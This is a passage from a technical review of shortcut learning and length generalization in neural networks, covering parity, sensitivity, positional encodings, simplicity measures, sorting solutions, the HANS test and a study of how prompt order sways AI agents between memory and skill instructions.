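These are best-case figures, since one successful run in 15 was enough. Even so, the transformer clearly needed many more examples as the sequences got longer, but the LSTM did not, because every extra number gave it another chance to learn the same update.

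Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the number of examples the transformer needs also grows much faster with the number of states. Whether it does depends on the format. From parity to addition modulo 20, with up to ten numbers, the number of examples the transformer needed grew about 600-fold in the aligned format but only 19-fold with chain of thought. The LSTM's grew more than 200-fold, but that ratio is not very informative because it starts from four examples.

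With outcome supervision, the transformer learned parity for up to 10 bits but not for up to 20, while the LSTM learned it for up to 30 bits from 54 examples. Chain of thought reversed the ranking. For parity with up to 20 bits, the LSTM needed 13,400 examples and the transformer needed 744. The partial sums in the chain of thought come after the whole input, so a recurrent network has to hold all the numbers in its hidden state while it writes, whereas a transformer can attend to the input directly.

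### Separate solutions for separate lengths

To find out whether learning one length helps with others, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared one network trained on all lengths with separate networks for each length. Their *sharing factor* is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where Nₙ is the number of examples that a network needs for length n alone, and N_joint is the number that one network needs for all the lengths together. Suppose nine separate networks need 100 examples each. If a joint network needs only 300, then κ = 3, and examples of one length have helped with the others. If it needs 900, then κ = 1 and nothing has carried over. A value below 1 means that mixing the lengths made learning harder.

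For addition modulo 5, the transformer's κ was around 1 or lower in every format. With chain of thought it was 0.28, so the joint network needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate networks combined. The recurrent networks' κ was well above 1 with outcome supervision and with the aligned format, but only about 1 with chain of thought. The pattern was the same for combining permutations of five objects, where order matters.

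Ebrahimi and colleagues infer that transformers learn a separate solution for each length and that these solutions compete for the network's capacity. The layout of the chain-of-thought format suggests how this could happen. To write the k-th partial sum, the network has to look up the k-th input number. If every input has the same length, that number is always the same distance back, and a positional lookup will find it. If the length varies, so does the distance, and a network that relies on position needs a different lookup for each length, much like the list of position pairs in Kawata and colleagues' network. The finding that 20 examples were enough for parity when every string had 30 bits fits this explanation. But example counts cannot confirm it, because they don't show where the networks attended. κ could also be lower because a shared method is harder to find in mixed data.

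Tests on longer sequences support the view that the transformers had no general method. At twice the maximum training length, their accuracy was close to chance in every configuration. Both recurrent networks were perfect or nearly perfect in most of the aligned configurations, but they were also close to chance with chain of thought. A recurrent architecture therefore helps only if the format lets the network use its step-by-step update.

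Length-specific solutions also matter within the training range. When a network uses them, its accuracy at one length is weak evidence of its accuracy at a length that was rare in the training data.

### Functions that depend on every symbol

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the difficulty of parity to its *sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of positions where changing one bit would change the answer. *Average sensitivity* is the mean over all inputs of a given length. The table gives the average sensitivity of three functions.

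| Function | Answer | 3 bits | 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | The more common bit | 1.5 | About 8 |
| Parity | Odd or even number of 1s | 3 | 101 |

For Majority with three bits, flipping one bit never changes the answer for 000 or 111. For each of the other six strings, two of the three possible flips change the answer, so the average number of such flips per string is 12/8 = 1.5. For long strings, this average grows with the square root of the length, since a single flip changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

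Attention usually gives each symbol little influence. If a head averages over n positions, changing one of them shifts the average by only about 1/n. To turn this small shift into a different answer, the network has to magnify it, either with large parameters or through *layer normalization*, which divides a vector by its standard deviation and so magnifies differences when that deviation is small. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer with fixed parameters needs more and more magnification to compute parity as the input gets longer. The First task doesn't require this growth, and the Majority task requires it only near a tie.

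Strong magnification makes a network fragile, because it also magnifies small errors in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin consider how much the output changes, on average, when the parameters move a tiny distance in a random direction. For long enough inputs, the mean squared change is at least

(average sensitivity) / 2n,

minus a term that becomes very small in wide networks. For parity, average sensitivity divided by n is 1 at every length. For First and Majority, it approaches zero. However small the change to the parameters, it will therefore spoil a parity solution on sufficiently long inputs. Such solutions occupy isolated points in parameter space, and the loss rises steeply around them.

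This helps explain why transformers struggle with parity and why a solution for short strings fails on longer ones. It doesn't prove that gradient descent can never find a solution. The theorem applies in the limit of long inputs, and it doesn't rule out learning the parity of a few fixed positions, which has low sensitivity at any length.

Random networks provide some evidence of the same bias. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that none of 10 million randomly chosen transformers computed the parity of five bits, whereas parity was well represented among random LSTMs. The comparison is more informative than the transformer result alone, because there are about 4.3 billion possible functions of five bits and a sample of 10 million could easily miss any one of them. The sensitivity of random transformers also fell as the strings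 got longer, while that of random LSTMs remained high for strings of up to 200 bits.

Transformers can nevertheless represent parity at every length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that does so with ordinary soft attention and no layer normalization. It also proves that one layer is not enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows only slightly faster than √n. The single-layer method of Liu and colleagues avoids this limit by using a wider network for longer inputs.

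### How much of the parameter space solves a task

Measuring how many parameter settings work is a more direct way to find out how precise a solution must be. Zhu and Chiang define the *exact-solution volume* as the fraction of settings, with every parameter between −B and B, that give the right answer on every input of length n. They calculated how this fraction shrinks with n for one-layer transformers. They then trained such networks on sequences of up to 51 symbols and tested them at about ten times that length, where guessing would score 50%.

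| Task | Exact-solution volume | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| First | Roughly constant | 100% |
| Majority | Proportional to 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Index | Proportional to 1/n³ | 59.6% |

In the Index task, the last token specifies a position, and the network has to return the symbol at that position. At these rates, the volume shrinks about 16-fold for Majority and 1,000-fold for Index between lengths 51 and 511.

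For First, attention only has to favour position 1, and a fixed range of parameters does this at any sequence length. For Majority, the boundary has to fall between (n − 1)/2 and (n + 1)/2 ones in a sequence of length n. As fractions of the sequence, these differ by only 1/n, so the boundary needs to be more precise in longer sequences.

For Index, the attention score must peak at position k for every possible k. The score at position k + Δ minus the score at position k is

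Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ),

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the network's parameters. Ideally, the first three are zero and δ is negative, so that the score falls off equally on both sides. An error in χ is multiplied by 2k² in the first bracket, which is 5,000 at position 50 and 500,000 at position 500. To be right at all positions, χ has to be within about 1/n² of zero and ℓ within about 1/n, which together give the factor of 1/n³. Training on 51 symbols doesn't require the precision that 511 symbols do.

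Zhu and Chiang tested this explanation by changing the network to prevent the error that grows with k². The volume for Index then shrank only as 1/n, and accuracy at the longest test length rose to 85%. Unmodified networks with smaller values of χ and ℓ were also more accurate on long inputs. The ranking of three tasks is weaker evidence, partly because the Majority network had no positional encoding while the other two did.

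Volume does not always predict accuracy. With a sinusoidal positional encoding, the volume for Majority shrinks much faster, as 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%. The calculation weights all parameter settings equally, whereas training starts in a particular region and moves in certain directions. The calculation also requires a correct answer on every input, but a Majority network can fail on near-ties and still get most random strings right.

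The results also depend on the attention mechanism. Zhu and Chiang multiply attention scores by log n, which keeps attention concentrated as the number of competing positions grows. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026), however, concludes that in its framework, transformers with the usual small constant in layer normalization cannot recognize any Boolean function at arbitrary lengths, except those that always give the same answer.

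### How positional encoding affects length generalization

The positional encoding can determine whether a solution works at longer lengths. In Zhu and Chiang's networks for First, encoding position j by the numbers j and j² led to perfect accuracy on long inputs. With sin j and cos j, the exact-solution volume was zero and accuracy fell to 55%. Sine and cosine repeat every 2π (about 6.28) positions, so 44 positions are almost exactly seven cycles, and position 45 has nearly the same code as position 1. Longer inputs contain more of these near-copies. Practical sinusoidal encodings combine many frequencies, which makes near-copies less likely.

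Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared nine positional encodings, including none at all. They trained transformers of three sizes on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. No encoding worked best for every task:

- Sinusoidal encodings generalized when the network had to look up a numbered position within a fixed range.
- Relative encodings succeeded at one-step induction, the task that an induction head performs.
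- For strings of one type of parenthesis with unlimited nesting, only a network without a positional encoding succeeded.

These results fit what each task requires. An induction head needs to know which token is next to which, and that relation is the same anywhere in the sequence. Checking parentheses requires only counts of the symbols so far. A transformer whose attention is limited to earlier tokens can obtain these counts without position codes, which could mislead it at new positions. But the parenthesis result is fragile, since only one of five seeds succeeded, in one of 27 combinations of size and encoding.

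### Predicting which tasks will generalize

Researchers have tried to predict length generalization by asking whether a task can be programmed using operations that transformers carry out naturally. RASP is a programming language designed for writing such programs, but it allows calculations with positions that real transformers cannot perform. RASP-L restricts those calculations. The RASP-L conjecture is that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

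*C-RASP* is a related language that moves information between positions only by counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far have some property, then compare or combine the counts. It can apply the nesting rule to one type of parenthesis, because this only requires comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses so far at each position. C-RASP cannot express parity, which requires the remainder when a count is divided by two.

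*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes how C-RASP relates to learning. Huang and colleagues had proved that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs if a program for the task exists in C-RASP[pos], which extends C-RASP with some positional operations. The proof assumes idealized training that picks the least complex transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. Only experiments support the reverse claim, that transformers fail if no such program exists.

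Small differences between tasks can change the prediction. Veitsman and colleagues prove that C-RASP[pos] can express finding the token after the first occurrence of a repeated symbol, but not the token after the last. A program can find the first occurrence by marking every symbol that has not appeared before, which leaves only one match. Whether an occurrence is the last depends on what comes later. C-RASP[pos] can also express copying a sequence if no token repeats, but not in general.

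Altabaa and colleagues tested C-RASP, without the positional extension, against six other theories. It predicted length generalization best, with 13 of 16 outcomes correct, but predicting failure on every task would have got 10 right. C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two parenthesis tasks with limited nesting and failure on one-step induction, where five of the 27 combinations of size and encoding generalized. C-RASP gives equal weight to all the positions it counts, whereas an induction head compares tokens to determine where to attend. The criterion for success was lenient, because one successful seed in any combination counted as success for the task.

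The predictions were less accurate for language models that were already extensively trained. Veitsman and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 strings of up to 50 symbols. The models copied repeated tokens almost perfectly, though the theory predicts that this is hard to generalize. They often failed to find the token after a first occurrence, which the theory predicts to be easy. However, short strings are a weak test of a theory about length. When the models copied filler Latin passages of about 500 tokens, their errors mostly began at tokens with more than one possible continuation, where the theory predicts difficulty.

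A prediction of failure can also be right for the wrong reason. C-RASP has no program for parity, so it predicts that transformers will fail at the task. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on strings of eight bits reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on their own training examples, so they had failed to learn the task at all, rather than learning a rule that broke at longer lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers learned parity for strings of up to ten bits from final answers alone, so the failure at eight bits must come from the training set-up and not from a limit on what transformers can represent.

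Altabaa and colleagues also trained transformers to determine whether a list of connections contained a particular one. The transformers failed to learn this from final answers but could learn it when the training data included an answer for every connection.

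## Whether shortcuts win because they are simpler

A common explanation for shortcut learning is that networks tend to learn the simpler of two rules that both fit the training data. On this view, a network copies the middle token because doing so is simpler than finding the trigger. The explanation is circular if "simpler" only means "easier for this network to learn". To test it, researchers have to measure each rule's simplicity independently, then check whether networks learn the simpler one.

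Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions of simplicity from earlier work and finds no consensus. The definitions disagree in the trigger task, though Paren suspects that most of them agree outside specially constructed examples, because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function.

### Four measures of simplicity

*Description length* is the length of the shortest complete description of a rule. Its ideal form is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes the rule, which depends on the programming language and which no general method can calculate. In the one-layer network of Kawata and colleagues, the natural way to describe a rule is to list the links it needs in the attention matrix. The middle-token shortcut needs separate links for each filler length, while the induction head needs a separate link for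 each trigger. With two triggers, the shortcut has the shorter list when there is one filler length, and the induction head does when there are six. In both cases, the analysis of the first two gradient steps also favours the rule with the shorter list. The count predicts the outcome only because it measures rules in the form in which this network stores them. In English, "copy the middle token" is just as short for six filler lengths as for one.

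*Frequency content* describes how rapidly a function's output changes as its input changes. A network trained to reproduce sin(x) + sin(10x) usually fits the slow wave before the fast one, a tendency called *spectral bias*. Researchers can calculate the frequencies from the target function before training, so the measure isn't circular. However, tokens have no natural scale on which one symbol is close to another. The nearest equivalent is *sensitivity*, which describes how readily the output changes when one token is replaced, and it doesn't separate the two rules in the trigger task. Replacing one filler or answer token with another changes a rule's output only if the rule copies that token.

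The *number of inputs a rule uses* is a measure of simplicity that is easier to apply to sequences. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that transformers learn interactions between a few inputs before interactions between many. The results on Dong's adding task fit this pattern. When K = 4, the shortcut needs two earlier tokens and the sum needs four, and the networks learned the shortcut. They learned the sum when K = 2, where both rules need two earlier tokens.

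*Depth of computation* is the number of steps that must be done one after another. By this measure, the middle-token shortcut is simpler than an induction head if the network has a code for each absolute position. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes a related 2023 finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data.

| Measure | Copy the middle token | Copy what followed the trigger | Simpler rule |
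|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, in attention links | Grows with the number of filler lengths | Grows with the number of triggers | Depends on the data |
| Sensitivity | One token matters | One token matters | Neither |
| Inputs used | The middle token, once the length is known | The answer and every place where the trigger could be | Shortcut |
| Depth, with absolute positions | One lookup | Usually two layers | Shortcut |

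Other measures describe a network after training. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) measures simplicity by the degree of polynomials fitted to a network's predictions along paths between data points. This can show that a trained network is simple, but predicting which of two rules a network will learn would require comparing the rules themselves before training.

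### Texture and shape in image classifiers

The best-known preference of this kind is in image recognition. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four networks had correctly recognized the original objects and textures. The table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture.

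| Viewer | Shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Texture is simpler in that a small patch is enough to recognize it. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70% of the time. But the preference for texture depended on the training data. The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the shape answer 81% of the time, even though the architecture was the same and shape was no simpler than before.

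Later work casts doubt on whether the networks preferred texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" in the mixed pictures included local shape, such as contours, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants also chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

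Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the images to reduce texture, and 83% when they shuffled large pieces of the images, which disrupts global shape. It kept only 28% when they shuffled smaller pieces, which also disrupts local shape. In that last test, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%, and people kept 76%. The results for texture and shape aren't fully comparable because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling removed more than four-fifths of the shape information. The safest reading is that the standard network depended heavily on local detail, including both texture and small shapes.

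### A simple feature that hides a complex one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided the circularity by fixing a measure of simplicity before training. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In their main data set, each example had 50 coordinates. One was linear, with one class above zero and the other below, so separating them took one piece. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands along a line, so separating them took four. Any one coordinate was enough to predict the class perfectly.

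To find out which coordinates a network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some of them among the test examples. The network ranked the classes no better than chance when the linear coordinate was shuffled, but shuffling all the others had no effect, even on its confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy using the others, so a lack of data or capacity doesn't explain the result.

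The result also held for images. Each picture in another data set had a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. Either half indicated the class, but all four networks tested relied only on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In the most striking experiment, a linear coordinate could predict the class of only 95% of examples, while coordinates with seven bands could predict all of them. Small fully connected networks still used only the simpler linear coordinate, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that didn't generalize, presumably by memorizing them.

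These experiments are good evidence that a measure chosen in advance can predict what a network learns, but they cover only data sets built around that measure. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly criticizes most earlier ways of measuring the bias.

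### Predictivity and availability

A network can favor a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the first property *predictivity* and the second *availability*. They generated data with two features whose predictivity and availability they could set separately. They made a feature more available by multiplying its values by a larger number, and less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which a model then had to undo.

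The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. When each feature predicted 90% of the labels, networks were biased toward the more available one. If that feature was available enough, they were biased toward it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks.

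Their theory gives a rule for how the two properties trade off. Write a for a feature's amplification and μ for the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A larger μ means higher predictivity. In a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the prediction depends more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

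A feature that predicts 90% of the labels has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that predicts 85% has μ ≈ 1.04. Amplifying the second about 1.24 times as much as the first would therefore be enough to reverse their order. Amplification does not have this effect in a purely linear network. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They trained networks to classify photographs in which the type of bird predicted 99% of the labels, and varied how well the background predicted them. The networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour helped the networks recognize birds more accurately when the background was misleading.

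Availability doesn't solve the circularity by itself. Hermann and colleagues define it as whatever makes a model use a feature more than the feature's statistics warrant, so a model's choice of feature can't be evidence that availability caused the choice. They avoid this problem in their experiments by setting each feature's amplification before training.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a different account of the trade-off, in which the amount of data matters. They model a network as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost

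L + N·D,

where L is the rule's description length, N is the number of training examples and D is the extra cost per example of its imperfect predictions. A longer but more accurate rule becomes the better choice when N exceeds

(difference in L) / (difference in D).

If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives a shorter total description only when there are more than 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of digits in which colour and small watermarks also carried information about the label. They report that networks switched from one feature to another as the training set grew, in line with the theory's predictions.

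Coextensive rules have the same D on the training distribution, so more data of the same kind never offsets the longer rule's greater L, as in the trigger task. The theory also implies that every network should learn the shorter rule, but in the question-formation and slot-matching experiments, networks trained with different seeds learned different rules. Marty and colleagues also note that L depends on the learner, whose built-in assumptions make some rules shorter to describe. This makes the explanation partly circular again, unless researchers estimate L for each rule separately and then predict which rule the network will learn.

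More data doesn't always help networks learn complex features. Paren trained networks to find the parity of an unknown half of a string's bits, and lengthened the string to make the feature less available. Transformers learned well from noisy labels but struggled with long strings, while fully connected networks did the opposite. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could lower a transformer's final accuracy because they slowed learning. Marty and colleagues' formula has no term for training time. The contrast between architectures is harder to interpret because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and, unlike the fully connected networks, used dropout and weight decay.

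### Whether position and length are available features

The experiments of Kawata and colleagues come close to testing the availability of position. Widening the range of filler lengths makes the middle-token rule less available but no less predictive, and the networks switch to the content rule. The max-sum ratio effectively measures availability, and an experimenter can calculate it before training.

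How available a position is depends on how the network encodes it. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested two-layer transformers on copying the token three places back, a purely positional rule. After training on sequences of up to 16 tokens, a network with rotary embeddings was perfect on sequences of 48, while a network with a learned embedding for each absolute position scored 0.37. The second network was accurate on the third of positions it had seen in training and near chance on the rest. The rule is one relation in the first network but a separate association for every position in the second, so even the rule's description length depends on the encoding.

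The encoding also affects content rules. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) reports that accuracy on longer induction sequences varied from 0.26 to 0.84 with the positional encoding. It attributes the lower scores to absolute encodings' poor support for the induction head's first step, which is to look back at the previous token. Absolute encodings can therefore make a positional shortcut easy to learn while making the induction head less reliable at new lengths.

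Some evidence suggests that trained language models use position independently of content. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much the word at each position contributed to each layer's computation. The resulting profiles correlated above 0.99 across eight natural texts and a scrambled one. This suggests that position is readily available to the models, but not that they misuse it. Recent words are often the most informative, and an average profile can hide large differences between individual predictions.

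The evidence on length is weaker. In Kawata and colleagues' network, the code for the final position also gives the length, so the network needs no extra computation to extract it. A direct test would vary how easy length is to extract while keeping its predictivity constant, as Hermann and colleagues did with their features, but none of these studies of position does that.

### Two ways to sort

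Sorting is the strongest counterexample to the idea that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that simple solutions generalize better. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a sorting task that a single layer can solve. The network reads a list of different whole numbers, such as 7, 2, 9, 4, and writes them in increasing order. At each step, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one it wrote. Most experiments used lists of 16 numbers, one attention head per layer and no positional encoding.

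The trained networks all sorted lists of the training length perfectly, but in two ways. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, and the researchers call these *single-stage*. The others, which they call *two-stage*, almost never produced a correct list. Single-stage solutions are simpler when measured by depth, but they failed on longer lists, which two-stage solutions sorted almost perfectly.

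Which solution a network learned depended on its initial parameters. With numbers up to 128 and the same initial scale in both layers, 26% of 100 runs were two-stage. All were two-stage when the researchers raised the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013, and none were when they instead raised the first layer's scale to 0.012. They suggest that a layer with larger initial parameters gets larger gradients and so develops first. The task and the depth of each solution stayed the same throughout, so depth can't explain the change.

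Networks were also more often two-stage when the task was harder. Nearly all were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Wider networks were more often single-stage. In another experiment with four layers and equal initial scales, none of the 50 networks relied on the first layer alone, although one layer would have been enough.

### Why small gaps matter

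The difference on longer lists comes largely from the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. If a list has K different numbers chosen at random from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the expected share of gaps that equal 1 is K/N. The table shows both for numbers up to 256.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
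| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Training lists of 16 numbers rarely contain many small gaps, but most gaps in long lists are small. In single-stage networks, attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, and later parts of the network apparently pick out the right one. Picking it out becomes harder when many candidates are close together. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of a single-stage network's attention, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage network. On lists eight times as long, the first-layer figures were 8.7 for the single-stage network and 3.1 for the two-stage network.

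In most two-stage networks, the first layer could handle gaps of 1 without the second, but large gaps required the second. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for its search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular larger number, the second usually attended to something between the current number and that one. The second layer then only has to rank the numbers in a short range rather than the whole vocabulary.

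Lists of consecutive numbers test this explanation. Among networks trained on 32 numbers, two-stage networks sorted these lists perfectly, while single-stage networks got 89% of individual predictions right. If the errors were independent, a single-stage network would make all 31 predictions after the first number correctly only about 3% of the time. Single-stage networks trained on 64 numbers, whose training data contained small gaps more often, made no mistakes on consecutive lists.

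The pattern reversed when the task was only to find the smallest number, in lists that could now contain duplicates and numbers up to 4,096. Both solutions were accurate at the training length of 16, but the single-stage one did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks had more trouble with duplicates. Suppose the minimum has attention score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if a₁ − a₂ > ln n, so more copies require a larger difference in scores. Gatmiry and colleagues think the extra layer may help with this, but they didn't analyse these networks in as much detail.

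Depth therefore predicts neither which solution a run will reach nor which will generalize. Generalization depends on whether the inputs that a solution handles badly become more common as length increases. The sorting result holds only for networks with one head per layer. With two heads, single-stage networks and one-layer networks also sorted long lists. A single stage therefore isn't inherently too simple to generalize, though with one head it was too imprecise in these experiments.

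The single-stage solution ignores the layout of the list and looks for the right number, though not precisely enough, so it isn't a structural shortcut either. The study is evidence against a general preference for shallow solutions, but not against the positional advantage that Kawata and colleagues found.

### Where sequences differ

The image and vector experiments show that a network can ignore a feature that predicts the answer perfectly if another is easier to extract, and that a change in the data can reverse its preference. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. But the experiments support only a limited conclusion about sequences, because sequence tasks have three properties that the experiments lack.

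The first is variable length. Image classifiers usually receive pictures of a fixed size, but sequences vary in length, and a longer one can change what a network has to do even if the rule stays the same. The gaps in sorting are an example. Attention is also harder to focus in a longer sequence because it is divided among more items. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) distinguishes the feed-forward network, which can apply the same calculation at any length because it works only on what attention has selected, from attention itself, which has to become selective enough to keep finding the right items.

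In Shah and colleagues' data, every feature has its own fixed coordinate, so the network never has to locate the relevant information. In a sequence, locating it is often the main part of the problem, and a rule based on location can compete directly with one based on content.

Finally, many sequence rules apply the same step repeatedly, and each step may depend on the last. A network that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, completes a chain of 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. An image classifier gives a single answer, so its errors don't accumulate like this. Repetition also affects which rule is simpler, because varying the training lengths makes a list of positions longer to describe but not a reusable step.

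## Position, length and template cues in large language models

Experimenters who build their own training data know which rules fit it, but almost nobody knows this for a large language model, because few people can inspect the trillions of tokens it learns from. If such a model favours long answers or the last instruction in its prompt, that cue may have been always right in the training data, usually right or irrelevant. Each possibility calls for a different explanation, and the model's behaviour alone is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers also usually have only one trained copy to test, so they cannot find out whether a different random seed would have changed the behaviour, as it did in small transformers that learned either a recency rule or a rarity rule.

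Cues also tend to occur together in natural text. A longer answer often contains more information and more formatting, and the latest instruction is often the most up to date. A wrong answer may come from a missing ability, as when a model copies the wrong line of a program because it cannot find the right one.

A controlled test therefore has to change the cue without changing the correct answer, the information needed to find it or the difficulty of the task. It also needs inputs on which the cue does no harm, to show that the model can do the task at all.

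### Word overlap as a substitute for meaning

An early test of this kind concerned *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to distinguish these strategies, covering word overlap and two narrower heuristics. The table gives a conflict input for each heuristic and the number of examples for and against it in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs.

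| Heuristic: the premise implies | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

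Conflict inputs made up only about 11% of the MNLI pairs with complete word overlap. In 133 of the 261 conflict pairs, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the first heuristic and handle these pairs with a second one, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 test pairs from templates, half of them conflict inputs. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it described something odd. Where an example depended on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

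HANS was used to test four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a transformer first trained on a large amount of other text. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was 84%. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer. When the heuristics gave the wrong answer, accuracy was mostly below 10%, whereas guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on these word-overlap examples but still scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

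Several findings suggest that BERT could tell subjects from objects. The same version had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require that distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, so its architecture did not prevent it from learning the task. The HANS sentences were hard but fair, since online participants got 76% right and three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants were about equally accurate whether or not the premise implied the hypothesis, so word overlap probably did not cause their errors.

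### Changing the order of two sources

The HANS scores come from 2019 models, but later studies use the same design. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) applies it to position. Along with a user's request, an AI agent (a language model that can operate software) may receive notes about the user from a memory system and a developer's standing instructions, called a skill. Pandey wrote 52 scenarios in which the memory and the skill contradict each other. In one, the memory records that the user always deploys software to one server address, but the skill requires another. The user just asks the agent to start the deployment, and a program then checks which address the agent used.

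Each scenario ran three times with the memory next to the request and three times with the skill next to it, using the same texts in both orders. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent followed the skill, first with the skill farther from the request and then with it nearer. It excludes runs in which the agent's choice was unclear.

| Model (tested in 2026) | Facts | Procedures | Format | Permissions |
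|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 69 | 48 → 76 | 39 → 21 | 77 → 95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 → 90 | 84 → 91 | 32 → 15 | 97 → 97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88 → 97 | 94 → 100 | 87 → 87 | 28 → 23 |

All three models shifted towards the nearer source for both facts and procedures. If order had no effect and these six comparisons were independent, all six would shift in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). But the comparisons are not fully independent because all three models were tested on the same scenarios, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all six. The evidence for an effect is moderate, and the effect looks largest in the smallest model.

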